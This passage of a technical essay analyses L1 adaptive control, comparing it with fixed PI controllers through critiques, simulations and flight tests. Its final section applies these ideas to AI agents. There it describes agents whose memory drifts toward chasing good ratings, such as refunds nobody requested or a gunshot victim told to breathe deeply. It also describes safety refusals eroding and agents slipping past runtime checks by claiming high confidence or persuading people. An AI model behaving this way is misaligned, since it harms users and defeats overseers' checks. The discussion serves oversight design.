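At ωc = 3, no constant θ̂ can stabilize the loop. The two roots add up to 4 − ωc, which is positive, so at least one has a positive real part, which makes the loop unstable. The delay column shows that the PI loop at ωc = 10 tolerates a delay of 0.114 seconds, the same figure that Cao and Hovakimyan's delay theorem guarantees for the L1 controller. The figures match because the linear system used to compute the theorem's guarantee is this PI loop.

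The loop is stable between 4 and 7.3, but the L1-norm condition does not certify it there. When it is met, this stricter condition gives the worst-case bound on the response, which holds from the first instant onwards. Having negative roots does not determine how far the plant strays before it settles.

The condition also covers a θ that varies, which matters for plants with several states, because a loop can be stable at every fixed θ and still become unstable as θ changes. The one-state example does not need the condition for stability. Its PI loop can be written as dx/dt = −(1+ωc−θ)·x + v and dv/dt = −ωc·x, where v is the accumulated part. The quantity ωc·x² + v² changes at the rate −2ωc·(1+ωc−θ)·x², which is never positive as long as θ stays below 1 + ωc. Any ωc above 4 therefore keeps the loop stable for every θ that stays at or below 5, however fast θ changes.

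Meeting the condition requires a wider filter, which passes more noise and, once it is wide enough, tolerates less delay. These drawbacks are small in this example. The delay margin peaks at 0.14 seconds near ωc = 6 and has barely dropped at ωc = 7.3.

In *Comments on L1-adaptive control*, an earlier paper on one-state plants, Ortega and Panteley go further and object that the stability condition "cannot be verified, even in basic examples". For a known range of θ, however, a designer can always find a wide enough filter for the one-state plant. No single filter satisfies the condition for every θ, but the PI controller has the same limitation, since its threshold of θ − 1 also rises with θ.

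On tracking, the example supports the same paper's criticism. If the command rises by one unit per second, the ideal model trails it by 1 unit. Under the PI controller with ωc = 10, the plant trails the command by 0.6 units if θ = 5, by 1.1 if θ = 0 and by 1.6 if θ = −5. These gaps never close, and they depend on θ, the parameter the learner is estimating. An L1 controller with a large Γ inherits them. If the command is constant, the plant reaches the right value in every case.

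### Other analyses of the same loop

Ortega and Panteley credit van Heusden and Dumont (2012) with a similar proof for L1 controllers that measure only an output. *Analysis of L1 adaptive state feedback control* (van Heusden, Talebian and Dumont, 2015) explains the mechanism for controllers that measure the whole state. Adding the filter creates a loop inside the controller, in which the estimate changes the control signal, the control signal changes the predictor, and the predictor's error changes the estimate. High gain in that loop forces the predictor to follow the measured state. It can do so only if θ̂·x equals whatever unknown term would explain the plant's motion, so the controller in effect inverts the ideal model. Van Heusden and colleagues find that this cancels the nonlinear features of the update rule, and that performance does not depend on the exact rule.

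The aircraft maker Saab wanted to know whether adaptive control could add value to its aircraft and missiles. In *Analysis of Linear L1 Adaptive Control Architectures for Aerospace Applications*, Pettersson, Åström and colleagues (2012) examined the version of L1 adaptive control that updates its estimates once per sample. While projection is inactive, which they describe as the normal operating range, this controller is linear with constant coefficients. It is a modified form of state feedback with integral action, which in aerospace use is essentially PID control.

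Pettersson and colleagues still found L1 augmentation useful. On a linear model of a fighter jet, they compared it with ordinary state feedback plus an integral. The L1 version suppressed disturbances at the plant's input much better but passed more measurement noise to the control surfaces. It also had a higher loop gain, so the comparison does not show that a fixed controller with equally high gain would have done worse. They acknowledge that many methods could arrive at the same controller. They value the L1 method because it is systematic, with three main settings for roll, pitch and yaw that the engineer can take from the bandwidth available in each channel.

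Knowing the equivalent controller also helped them with implementation. Hovakimyan's group advised setting the update rate by the speed of the available computer, which is awkward when the computer must also run many other flight tasks. The linear analysis shows that the rate determines how high in frequency the reversed model stays accurate, so engineers can choose the rate on that basis. A later Saab project by Myleus, Simon and Rosander put an L1 controller on top of state feedback for an agile fighter and reported more robustness across the flight envelope.

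Ioannou, Annaswamy and colleagues (2014) are much harsher in *L1-Adaptive control*. Ortega is a co-author, so they are not an independent group of critics. They compare L1 control with MRAC instead of with a PI controller, and conclude that the filter worsens both performance and the provable margins for robust stability. They add that a very high Γ makes the update equation stiff, so a computer must take tiny time steps to solve it correctly.

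In the one-state example with x near 1, the simplest method of stepping the predictor and the estimate forward becomes unstable unless each step is shorter than about 1/Γ seconds. That is a tenth of a millisecond at Γ = 10,000 and a microsecond at Γ = 1,000,000. Citing this kind of instability, *What is L1 adaptive control* (2013) argues that the designers of L1 control mistook numerical oscillations for a property of fast adaptation and inserted a filter to hide them, while the estimates behind the filter went on oscillating without converging. It also calls comparisons with a numerically unstable MRAC misleading, since no competent designer would run MRAC at such gains.

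The complaint about unfair comparisons is reasonable, but the exact equations of the simplified MRAC loop also oscillate, at a frequency of about √Γ, so the oscillation is not only numerical. Stiff solvers and the once-per-sample update also avoid much of the numerical problem.

The filter makes the loop more tolerant of delay but less tolerant of a plant that responds more strongly than expected. On the simplified loop of the previous section, the fixed PI controller does better than the adaptive controller with or without the filter. It tolerates as much delay as the L1 controller, and it tolerates any increase in the plant's response. It amplifies fast sensor noise about 10 times, while the L1 controller at Γ = 10,000 amplifies noise near its internal frequency about 1,000 times. So on this simple plant, replacing the learner with its limit, the PI controller, keeps the performance and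 removes two weaknesses. A second-order filter, or the fuller L1 design that also estimates the plant's response, would narrow the gap.

### The proponents had described the limit first

Hovakimyan's group had published much of this before the critics did. Kharisov, Kim, Wang and Hovakimyan wrote in the abstract of a 2011 conference paper that "the L1 adaptive controllers approximate an implementable non-adaptive linear controller", as quoted by Ortega and Panteley. Kim and colleagues then used this result to choose the L1 filter. They rewrote the reference system without the unknown terms, recognised it as a disturbance observer (a fixed controller that estimates the disturbance from a model and subtracts it), and applied the design methods for disturbance observers.

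In *L1 Adaptive Control and its Transition to Aerospace Applications*, Hovakimyan (2012) likewise told a conference audience that, under fast adaptation, the L1 controller reaches the input-output behaviour of internal model control, a fixed design from the 1980s, which Hovakimyan calls the "limiting controller". In a doctoral thesis from the group, *L1 adaptive output-feedback control architectures* (2014), Kharisov presents the near-linear behaviour as an advantage. A linear aircraft responds twice as much to twice the stick movement, which a pilot can learn to predict.

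Ortega and Panteley call the 2011 sentence unusually candid but object to the derivation behind it. The derivation ignores the effect of starting values, which can matter in nonlinear systems, and it passes a small estimation error through an accumulator, where in principle the error could build up without limit. Their identity has the same accumulated term, but their second result shows that the error feeding it goes to zero. The concern about build-up applies to the controller's formula taken alone. When the loop around the controller is stable, the PI part counteracts whatever accumulates, and the L1 performance bound already accounts for this.

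They also object that the bound assumes the predictor starts at the plant's exact state, which no sensor can guarantee. In the one-state example, if the initial forecast is off by ε₀, the argument with V gives a limit of √(ε₀² + 4θmax²/Γ) on the prediction error. Increasing Γ can no longer push this limit to zero, but a small initial mismatch raises it by only about the size of the mismatch.

### How far the replies reach

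In a public notice, Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois calls the claims of Ioannou and colleagues "plainly wrong" and says that Ortega and Panteley's paper on one-state plants makes similar errors. The group offers a rebuttal document for each. The notice does not mention the later proposition for plants with any number of states, but the group and its collaborators have made several technical points elsewhere that bear on it.

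One objection is that real uncertainty is neither constant nor linear. Cao and Hovakimyan, in *L1 Adaptive Output Feedback Controller*, treat nonlinear uncertainties that vary over time, with no limit on how fast. Ortega and Panteley's convergence proof does not cover such plants, but the identity still holds, at least when the controller measures the whole state and the unknown term enters where the controls do. If any function of time and state replaces θ·x, the plant's motion still determines the sum of that function and u. The learner's term may then persist, but by the proponents' bound its effect is small when learning is fast. A learner fast enough for the theorem to be useful can therefore improve little on the fixed controller.

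Another reply concerns limits on the actuators. A tail surface cannot move past its stops, so the plant receives a clipped signal, sat(u), instead of u. A plain PI controller keeps accumulating error while the surface is stuck, and then overshoots. Pettersson and colleagues point out that an L1 designer can put the same clipping into the predictor, so that the learner does not mistake the missing deflection for a change in the aircraft, and that the linear reduction loses this feature. Repeating the substitution with clipping included gives

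du/dt = ωc·(r − x) − ωc·dx/dt − ωc·(u − sat(u)) − ωc·θ̃·x

The extra term pulls u back towards what the actuator can deliver. Engineers routinely add such a term, called anti-windup, to PI controllers. So the reply is right that a linear controller doesn't fully describe the limit, but the limit is still a fixed controller. The L1 design has the advantage that the correction comes with the predictor and needs no separate design.

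Hovakimyan's main argument for the L1 structure is that it never has to invert the desired dynamics explicitly. If a controller measures only an aircraft's position, it has to differentiate that measurement twice to work out the unknown force, which greatly amplifies noise. Internal model control does this with an inverse model and a filter that keeps the noise tolerable. The L1 predictor runs forwards, and its fast correction loop produces an approximate inverse, so nobody has to write one down.

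If the ideal model is nonlinear, the two routes produce different results, because filtering and inverting no longer commute. For example, a signal that alternates between 1 and 3 has an average of 2, whose square is 4, but the average of its squares is 5. Hovakimyan shows that internal model control can make large transient errors for this reason, and Wang and Hovakimyan have designed an L1 controller for nonlinear ideal models.

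This reply is strong for plants with partial measurements. It is weaker for the plants in Ortega and Panteley's proof, where measuring the whole state makes differentiation unnecessary. For those plants, as long as the controls act on the state in a known and constant way, even a nonlinear ideal model dx/dt = f(x) + r gives a controller that is nonlinear but still fixed: u = −ωc·x + ωc·∫(f(x) + r)dt.

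The fast estimation loop is also convenient because it runs entirely inside the computer, so engineers can modify it without changing the control law. In one example from Kharisov's thesis, a NASA crew launch vehicle, which becomes lighter and more agile as it burns fuel, used a predictor that changes over time so that the desired response could change without switching controllers. In another, on anaesthesia, a special start-up routine for the predictor let the controller take over smoothly from the doctor. These examples support having a predictor, but they don't show that learning improves control beyond what the limiting controller would achieve.

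The University of Illinois page compares L1 directly with PI control and comes close to the same conclusion by starting from a PI controller. It derives an "L1-type PI controller" by feeding the accumulator with the prediction error and filtering the output. The designer can then raise the accumulator's gain as far as the computer allows. The page describes this as the main benefit because it lets the controller compensate for rapid changes. But when that gain is very high, the L1-type controller becomes an ordinary PI controller whose gains are set by the filter. Rapid changes pass through the filter only up to ωc, as they would with the PI controller.

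### Whether it deserves the name "adaptive"

Both sides accept that the filter restricts what the controller can cancel, and that the linear designs behave like a fixed controller in the limit of very fast adaptation. They disagree about whether approaching that limit through adaptation is worthwhile, and about what to call it.

Ortega and Panteley call a controller adaptive when the ideal control signal depends on unknown parameters, which must then be estimated. By that definition, the filter makes L1 control non-adaptive, and they put "adaptive" in quotation marks in their titles. They also reject the claim that the design "decouples" learning from control. Classical adaptive control partly separates the two by learning slowly, so that the estimates hardly change while the plant responds. L1 control instead learns quickly, and in their reading faster learning only brings the controller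 to its PI limit sooner.

Hovakimyan has conceded part of the objection to calling the controller adaptive. In *Comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers*, Kharisov, Hovakimyan and Åström (2014) write that "it may not be appropriate to call the controllers adaptive" in the special case where they estimate only an input disturbance and the loop is therefore linear. This covers the simplified loop used for the margins in the previous section, but not the full version with θ̂·x. Ortega, Panteley and Bobtsov (2016) responded to that paper in *Comments on ‘comparison of architectures and robustness of model reference adaptive controllers’*. In the same year, *IEEE Control Systems Magazine*, which had published a long article by Hovakimyan and colleagues in 2011, published *Adaptation is unnecessary in L1 adaptive control*. The word is still used in the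 literature, and Tao and colleagues applied it to an L1 design in 2026.

An L1 controller with a very large Γ retains almost nothing from past disturbances. Suppose a gust hits an aircraft, the controller recovers, and an identical gust arrives an hour later. A PI controller that starts from the same state each time responds to both gusts in the same way. The L1 controller's two responses are nearly the same, because its estimate follows whatever is acting on the aircraft at the moment. A slower adaptive controller whose estimates had converged could handle the second gust better than the first.

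## Simulations and flight tests of L1 controllers

If an L1 controller behaves almost like a fixed one, a successful test of it is weak evidence about learning, because the matching fixed controller might have done equally well. To show that learning helped, engineers would have to run both in the same conditions and see the fixed one do worse. Flying both is expensive, but the published settings for some tests are complete enough to calculate how the fixed controller would have behaved.

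### Rohrs's example and the two carts

Hovakimyan and colleagues simulated L1 control on Rohrs's example, the plant whose unmodelled fast dynamics destabilise MRAC. They used two commands that oscillated around 0.3, one with an amplitude of 1.85 at 16.1 radians per second and the other with an amplitude of 2 at 8 radians per second.

Under the faster wave, MRAC's gains drifted until the output grew without limit. Under the slower one, the gains briefly entered an unstable region, and the output suddenly swung widely before recovering. A damping term in the update rule stopped the drift at a strength of 0.2 but only slowed it at 0.1. Even at 0.2, the shape of the response to a sudden step in the command changed a lot with the size of the step. The L1 controller, with Γ = 1,000, kept the output and the estimates bounded under both waves. Its responses to steps of 1, 2 and 3 were scaled copies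 of one another.

Besides having a filter, the L1 controller used projection to keep its estimate of the feedback term between −10 and 10, while the MRAC controller had no such limits. Since the true plant becomes unstable only when the feedback gain exceeds about 17, similar limits might have kept the MRAC controller stable even without a filter.

The benchmark can also be passed without a learner. With these settings, Ortega and Panteley's substitution gives the following fixed controller in the limit of fast adaptation:

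u = −2.5·x + 7.5·∫(r − x)dt

A stability calculation on the true plant, including its fast dynamics, shows that this PI loop stays stable until both gains are about 4.4 times as large. The gains are fixed, so they cannot drift. Under the faster wave, the output would ripple by 0.06 around its average, compared with 0.34 for the ideal model. The controller is safe here because it responds only weakly to the fast wave. Any linear controller would also produce the scaled step responses.

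In the other benchmark, a spring of unknown stiffness connects two carts. The controller pushes one cart but measures only the position of the other, through a noisy sensor. A random force disturbs the second cart, and the control signal arrives up to 0.05 seconds late. Hovakimyan and colleagues show results for five combinations of stiffness and delay, with stiffness ranging from 0.25 to 1.75 newtons per metre. In all five, the second cart moved one metre to its target in about 15 seconds.

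The simulation included no other controller for comparison, but the one it used was in a sense already fixed. That controller recalculates its estimate every millisecond with a linear formula and has no projection. Pettersson and colleagues found that this type of update produces a linear controller with constant coefficients. The simulation therefore shows that a single fixed design can cope with a sevenfold range of stiffness.

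Simulations from outside Hovakimyan's group have been less favourable. In *Performance analysis of a simple L1-adaptive controller*, Boskovic and Mehra (2013) compared L1 control with two standard methods: direct adaptive control, which adjusts the controller's settings, and indirect adaptive control, which estimates the plant and calculates the settings from the estimates. In their application, the indirect method significantly outperformed L1 control both with and without a time delay, though one application doesn't establish a general ranking.

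### Rohrs's example in the air

A team led from the Naval Postgraduate School in California rebuilt Rohrs's example around a small unmanned aircraft. *Experimental Validation of L1 Adaptive Control* (Dobrokhodov, Kaminer and colleagues, 2011) describes the tests. Its co-authors include Hovakimyan and other developers of the method, but also Lena Valavani, who co-wrote the original counterexample. In a related paper, Xargay, Dobrokhodov and colleagues propose the set-up as a general way to verify adaptive flight controllers.

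The aircraft kept its commercial autopilot. An adaptive controller on a second onboard computer adjusted the turn-rate command sent to the autopilot. The aircraft and autopilot together served as the plant, and software added artificial dynamics to their measured output. These dynamics were slower and less damped than those in Rohrs's original, which made the problem harder. They made the plant respond half a cycle late at 1.6 radians per second, so this was the dangerous frequency.

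The team tuned an MRAC controller and an L1 controller to follow slow commands about equally well and to tolerate about the same delay, 0.15 seconds in simulation. This makes the comparison fairer than most in the literature. The team then moved to hardware-in-the-loop simulation, in which the real flight computer controls a simulated aircraft.

MRAC followed waves of 0.1 and 0.5 radians per second. At 1 radian per second, it commanded turn rates of up to 100 degrees per second during a burst of about 20 seconds, and only the autopilot's limits protected the simulated aircraft. At 1.6 radians per second, it became unstable. A version with extra damping in the update rule stayed stable throughout but followed even slow commands poorly. The L1 controller tracked the slowest wave precisely and remained stable at every frequency, though its tracking worsened steadily above its filter's bandwidth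 of 0.6 radians per second. Dobrokhodov and colleagues report that the flights confirmed the L1 controller's stability and predictable behaviour with the injected dynamics.

The same substitution as before gives the fixed controller for this design. With y for the measured turn rate and u for the rate requested from the autopilot, it is

u = r − 0.4·y + 0.6·∫(r − y)dt

This loop is also stable on the team's model of the aircraft with the artificial dynamics added. The comparison with MRAC shows that filtering prevents the failure Rohrs and colleagues discovered, but a PI controller with these gains would have prevented it too.

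The team also flew the aircraft with an aileron or the rudder jammed. The L1 controller recovered quickly, whereas the autopilot without it would have gone unstable. This is good evidence for adding a second control loop around the autopilot, but it doesn't separate the benefit of learning from the benefit of the extra feedback.

The published settings are also relevant to the warning in *L1-Adaptive control* about numerical instability at very high gains. The flight computer used a Γ of 30,000 and solved the equations in steps of 10 milliseconds, which Dobrokhodov and colleagues say they chose to ensure numerical stability. By their equations, however, the loop between the predictor and the estimate oscillates at about √(1.5 × 30,000), or 212 radians per second, so it advances about 2.1 radians per step. The solver they name is stable for an undamped oscillation only up to about 1.7 radians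 per step.

If the flight code followed the published equations, the estimate would have oscillated more and more widely until it reached the limits set by projection. The filter would have reduced the largest oscillation projection allowed, 1 radian per second, to less than 0.2 degrees per second before it reached the autopilot. The controller could still fly well, because the filter passes on the average of the oscillations, so a good flight would not be evidence that the estimate had settled near the right value.

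### A model airliner past the stall

NASA's AirSTAR programme flew the best-documented tests of L1 control. Its aircraft is a jet-powered, 5.5 percent scale model of an airliner, with a wingspan of 6.5 feet and a take-off weight of 54 pounds. Its builders also scaled its weight and motion so that the results carry over to a full-size aircraft. A safety pilot takes off and lands by radio control. In between, a research pilot flies from a cockpit on the ground, where computers run the experimental controller and send commands to the aircraft.

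Software can make the aircraft less stable while it flies. It takes over two of the four elevator segments, which control pitch, and moves them to push the nose further from where it should be. This leaves the pilot with half the usual pitch control. The software also uses the spoilers, panels on the wings, to reduce the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling. At 100 percent degradation the aircraft is neutrally stable, meaning it has no tendency to return after a disturbance, and at 125 percent it is unstable.

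The Advanced Controls Research Lab, Hovakimyan's group at the University of Illinois, lists five series of L1 flights between September 2009 and May 2011. The lab's *March ’10 Deployment* reports that on 24 March 2010 the L1 controller flew the aircraft for about 14 minutes of a 16-minute flight. The engineers reduced the aircraft's stability from normal to neutral, then also locked the two left elevator segments. The pilot could still fly the required pattern.

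Hovakimyan, Irene Gregory of NASA, and colleagues give more detail about the later flights. In June 2010, the pilot noticed no difference at 50 percent degradation. At 75 percent, roll control was slightly worse. At 100 percent, the aircraft remained stable, but its roll rate kept oscillating by about 20 degrees per second after a roll command. The controller could not handle 125 percent.

The June flights also included attempts to fly past the stall, where the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift. One wing of this aircraft drops abruptly when that angle reaches about 13 degrees, and the pilot had to hold 18 degrees without banking more than 45. All three attempts with the stick connected directly to the control surfaces failed, with roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Both attempts succeeded when the pilot flew with the L1 controller, which kept the roll rate within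 20 degrees per second and the bank angle within 15 degrees. In one of them, the pilot held the angle for more than seven seconds. At the time, no other controller had flown this aircraft past the stall.

Landing tests followed in September 2010. The pilot approached a virtual runway from 100 feet left of its centreline and had to correct in time to touch down in a marked box. Pilots rate such tasks on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is excellent and 10 means the aircraft is uncontrollable.

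| Stability removed | No feedback controller | L1 controller |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 |
| 100% | 10 | 5 |
| 125% | no rating reported | 7 |

The stall and landing tests both compared the L1 controller with flying the aircraft without feedback, and any competent feedback controller should improve on that. AirSTAR's flight computer also held a conventional feedback controller that the crew could select, but Hovakimyan and colleagues report no results for it in these tasks. The L1 system included an ordinary fixed controller that added stability in pitch and roll, which may account for some of the improvement.

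The flights confirm the predicted trade-off that a wider filter allows tighter control but reduces the delay the aircraft can tolerate. The designers had aimed for a tolerance of at least 0.125 seconds. In June, the engineers increased the delay step by step, and the aircraft tolerated a total of about 0.147 seconds. For later work past the stall, they wanted tighter control, so they widened the pitch filter, which reduced the tolerance to 0.117 seconds. An engineer made this adjustment between flights, so it is not evidence that the controller could find a suitable bandwidth by itself.

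### The same aircraft with a fixed controller

Also in September 2010, NASA and Boeing did compare a fixed controller with an adaptive one on AirSTAR, but the adaptive controller was a rival to L1. In *Flight Test of Composite Model Reference Adaptive Control (CMRAC) Augmentation*, Gregory, Gadient and Lavretsky flew a fixed baseline, a conventional feedback controller that included a PI part, first alone and then with CMRAC added. CMRAC extends MRAC by learning from prediction errors as well as tracking errors. The two versions flew successively on the same day and faced similar commands and faults.

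The table puts their results next to those of the L1 controller from June.

| Condition | L1 controller | Fixed baseline | Baseline with CMRAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest added delay tolerated | 0.125 s | 0.070 s | 0.065 s |
| 50% of stability removed | Pilot noticed no difference | No complaint | Pilot reported a roll oscillation |
| 75% removed | Slightly worse roll control | Pilot reported a roll oscillation | Same report, with larger roll motion |
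| 100% removed | Stable, with continuing roll oscillation | Roll oscillation ended the manoeuvre | Larger roll oscillation ended the manoeuvre |

With an added delay of 0.025 seconds, CMRAC followed pitch commands with less oscillation and less control surface movement than the baseline. It also moved the surfaces less when following pitch commands in smooth air with no faults. However, some of its roll and yaw estimates kept changing even when there was little roll or yaw motion. Gregory and colleagues recognise this as typical of parameter drift, the problem from Rohrs's example, although their design included projection and another safeguard against it. They recommend more analysis and tuning.

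Even this comparison has flaws. The adaptive version flew through much more turbulence, which could explain part of its worse roll behaviour. The delay test disadvantaged the baseline, because the added delay increased just as the baseline was reversing a pitch command. The longest delays that the two controllers tolerated differed by 0.005 seconds, which is one step of the test and too small to rank them. The results still show why it is useful to fly a fixed controller for comparison. Without the baseline flight, readers might have credited CMRAC with every manoeuvre that the aircraft completed, although the baseline completed most of them too.

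The L1 controller did better than both in the table, but it flew three months earlier in different weather, and its designers had chosen its filters specifically to tolerate delay. The equations that Hovakimyan and colleagues published for the AirSTAR controller point to an explanation other than L1's faster learning.

Like the two-cart controller, the AirSTAR controller uses a linear formula with constant coefficients to recalculate its estimates 600 times a second from the latest prediction error. Its filters are also linear. The predictor's settings change in special conditions, such as very high speed or flight past the stall, but they follow a schedule that engineers wrote in advance. Apart from that schedule and the physical limits of the control surfaces, the controller is fixed. The table therefore compares two fixed designs and one that learns, and a fixed design produced the best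 results. On this reading, Hovakimyan's method is a good way to design a fast linear controller, and Pettersson and colleagues came to value it for roughly the same reason.

Hovakimyan and colleagues describe the L1 controller's behaviour in the attempts past the stall as predictable and repeatable. That is a strength for a pilot, but it is also what one would expect of a controller that carries nothing over from one attempt to the next.

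### A Learjet with hidden faults

L1 control first flew on a crewed aircraft in 2015, at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The US Air Force Test Pilot School led the tests as a student project called HAVE CLASS. The team was two B-52 pilots, an F-16 pilot and two engineers, who planned and carried out the flights as work towards their master's degrees (Amber, 2015, *TPS students 'stay classy' during test management project*). Hovakimyan's group worked with the aircraft's operator, Calspan, to install the controller.

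Calspan's Learjet has a computer system that can make it fly like a different aircraft. The Advanced Controls Research Lab's *Learjet* describes 16 altered configurations, each at several levels of severity. The changes included weaker controls, a shifted centre of gravity, and coupling between controls, so that a command in one direction also caused motion in another. After a week of ground checks, the team flew for two weeks, making two 1.9-hour flights a day. The pilots rated how the aircraft handled in tasks such as landing from an offset approach, and the team measured how much extra gain and delay the control loop could tolerate.

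Cotting, Jeffrey and colleagues (2016) report in *Can I get L1 on?* that the L1 controller restored consistent and safe handling in all the altered configurations. Some of these strongly tended to make the pilot and the aircraft work against each other, as when a pilot's late corrections amplify a swing. The controller received no information about which fault was active, and no separate system tried to identify it.

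These flights are the strongest evidence from any L1 flights that the method works in practice. The aircraft was full-size, the faults were varied and hidden from the controller, and the pilots came from outside the development group. The reporting was less independent, since Hovakimyan and other members of the group co-wrote the paper. Cotting and colleagues present the results as recovery from the altered handling, so the baseline is an aircraft that the test system had deliberately made worse. Their summary mentions no flights with the equivalent fixed controller.

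A fixed PI controller can handle many unidentified faults if its gains are high enough and the delays are short enough, so hiding the fault does not by itself make learning necessary.

Behaving much like a fixed controller could even help an L1 controller win approval. Hovakimyan and colleagues note that regulators certify airliner controls using gain and phase margins calculated at every operating point. *L1 Adaptive Flight Control System*, by Xargay, Hovakimyan and colleagues, identifies the lack of similar tools for nonlinear systems as an obstacle to certifying adaptive control. The more closely an L1 controller follows its linear limit, the more of the existing procedure engineers can apply to it.

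The Learjet would suit the missing comparison because its computers can reproduce the same fault on demand. A test team could alternate between the L1 controller and its fixed limit, using the same filter bandwidth for both and not telling the pilot which was active. Repeating each fault later in the flight would also show whether the L1 controller handled it better the second time.

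## Which assumptions of the control proof hold for AI agents

Few AI systems meet all the conditions of the proof by Hovakimyan and colleagues, and which ones they fail to meet depends on what the system does. The table compares a robot arm that keeps tuning its movements, a video recommendation service, and a language-model agent with tools and memory.

| Assumption | Robot arm | Video recommender | Language-model agent |
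|---|---|---|---|
| The controller measures the state | Mostly: joint angles and speeds | Partly: clicks, but not satisfaction | Partly: whatever text reaches it |
| The unknown part has a known limit | Often, from physics | For the catalogue, but not for users' reactions | Rarely |
| The goal stays fixed | Yes | The formula does, but users' tastes shift | Not reliably |
| Learning reaches action through one channel | Usually: motor commands | Usually: the ranking | No, unless someone builds one |
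| Actions can be averaged | Usually | Across many users | Only as probabilities |
| Later action can correct an error | Until something breaks | Often | Depends on the tool |

### What the agent sees and what the designer can bound

An L1 controller compares its forecast with the measured state at every instant. In *From Refusal to Recovery*, Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) model a language-model agent as seeing only a description of the world, such as the HTML of a web page, not its true state. The true state can include things that no page contains, such as how much risk the user will accept.

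This limits any safety check, however good the learner is. Suppose an email asks an agent to pay an invoice, and the email may be forged. Let α be the chance that the check allows the payment when the email is forged, and β the chance that it blocks the payment when the email is genuine. Let δ measure how different the two cases look to the check, from 0 (identical) to 1 (always distinguishable). Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, prove that

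α + β + δ ≥ 1.

If δ is 0.5, a check that passes at most 1% of forged requests has to block at least 49% of genuine ones. If the forgery is perfect, δ is 0 and more data of the same kind doesn't help. The agent can still be safe by doing something that is harmless whether the request is genuine or forged, such as phoning the supplier, or by handing the decision to a person.

L1 control also requires a known limit on the size of the unknown term. For a robot arm, an engineer can usually bound the payload and the friction, although *Real-DRL* (Mao, Cai and Sha, 2025) warns of conditions such as freezing rain that are hard to simulate or predict. A language-model agent has no comparable number. Its action is a string of text, and limiting the string's length doesn't limit its effects, since a one-word reply can approve a large purchase. Pandya and colleagues therefore limit outcomes, requiring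 their shopping agent to keep the cart under the user's budget. That works for money, but a limit on damage to someone's reputation is much harder to write down.

### A goal that moves with the lessons

The learner in L1 control changes an estimate but can't change the ideal model, which defines good behaviour. An agent that learns from feedback can end up changing both. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a customer-service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds to customers who never asked for them. In one of the paper's tests, a medical agent with a memory of well-received reassurance told a user with a gunshot wound to take deep breaths.

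*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes how the agent saves interactions that earned good feedback and later retrieves the ones that resemble the current case. Although nobody edits its instructions, the agent gradually comes to pursue good ratings instead of the customer's or the company's interest. An output filter would delay the resulting refunds but not prevent them.

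A recommender is an intermediate case. Its formula may stay fixed for years, but its recommendations change what people watch, and so change the data it later learns from.

### Several routes from learning to action

In L1 control, everything the learner contributes passes through the filter. Shao and colleagues list four ways an agent's experience can change its behaviour: retraining the model, storing memories, making or importing tools, and rearranging the order in which steps or cooperating agents run. A slow copy of the weights slows only the first. In one test, a coding agent whose weights did not change refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it built up a memory and 54.4% afterwards.

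All four routes must still end in an action, such as a tool call. A designer can therefore recreate the single channel by checking every action just before it runs, regardless of what the agent has learned or where it stored it. Wan and colleagues make this a condition of their guarantee and call it the no-bypass rule. If the learner can bypass the check some fraction of the time, that fraction of its unsafe actions gets through.

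An agent can bypass a check in ways that are easy to miss. If a check waives its test whenever the agent reports high confidence, the agent can avoid the test by reporting high confidence. An agent could also persuade a person to act for it, which a check on tool calls would not cover. Pandya and colleagues ran simulations in which a language model could affect a car only by advising the driver, played by a second language model. One version of the driver followed the advice only if it sounded urgent enough.

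### What a slow copy does to a harmful preference

An AI agent can't send half an email the way a controller can halve a rudder deflection. When an agent either takes an action or doesn't, averaging can apply only to how often it takes that action. Averaging can also go wrong for robots, since the average of passing an obstacle on the left and passing it on the right is a collision.

Suppose a learner suddenly comes to prefer a harmful action every time. The acting policy moves 1% of the way towards the learner at each update and takes 1,000 actions per update. After n updates, it chooses the harmful action with probability 1 − 0.99ⁿ. That gives 10 harmful actions in the first update and 395 in the fiftieth. If the operator catches the fault after 50 updates, the total is about 10,900, compared with 50,000 if the learner had acted directly. The same delay would lose 78% of the benefit of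 a good change over those 50 updates.

| Fault caught after | Harmful actions, learner acting directly | Harmful actions with the slow copy | Share avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 updates | 10,000 | 530 | 95% |
| 50 updates | 50,000 | 10,900 | 78% |
| 200 updates | 200,000 | 114,300 | 43% |
| 500 updates | 500,000 | 401,700 | 20% |

However long the fault lasts, this slow copy never avoids more than 99,000 harmful actions.

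These figures assume that the operator resets the acting policy as well as repairing the learner. If the operator repairs only the learner, the acting policy drifts back at 1% per update and takes about 39,100 more harmful actions on the way, bringing the total to exactly 50,000. In that case, the slow copy has only spread the same harm over a longer period.

The benefit of the slow copy also depends on how the operator discovers the bad preference. A scheduled inspection happens at the same time either way, so the slow copy reduces the number of harmful actions that precede it. But if the operator relies on people noticing the harm, and each harmful action has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being noticed, discovery takes 10,000 harmful actions on average, with or without the slow copy. Testing the learner itself is better, because its bad preference is at full strength from the first update.

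Many systems average scores or weights instead of probabilities and then take the action with the highest score, so their behaviour can switch all at once. Suppose the old policy scores the safe action 1 point above the harmful one, and the learner now scores the harmful one 1 point above the safe one. The averaged scores cross at update 69, so an operator who catches the fault at update 50 sees no harmful actions. If the learner instead scores the harmful action 3 points higher, the averaged scores cross at update 29, and about 22,000 harmful actions follow by update 50. The averaging rate is the same in both cases, so the rate alone doesn't determine how quickly behaviour changes.

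### Errors that later action cannot correct

How serious 10,900 harmful actions are depends on whether anyone can undo them. People can refile documents that an agent misfiled, but they can't take back customer records that it emailed to strangers.

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) sorts an agent's actions into four classes. Reading a file changes nothing. Creating a file is reversible, because deleting it restores the earlier state. Booking a ticket is compensable: the agent can cancel it, but for a fee. Deleting the only copy of some data is irreversible. The paper also separates the agent's context, which an operator can always roll back, from the state of the world, which is only partly recoverable. Restoring last week's weights and memories returns the agent to its earlier state, but it doesn't unsend the emails the agent has sent since then. A better planner can't make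 the agent's past actions easier to undo.

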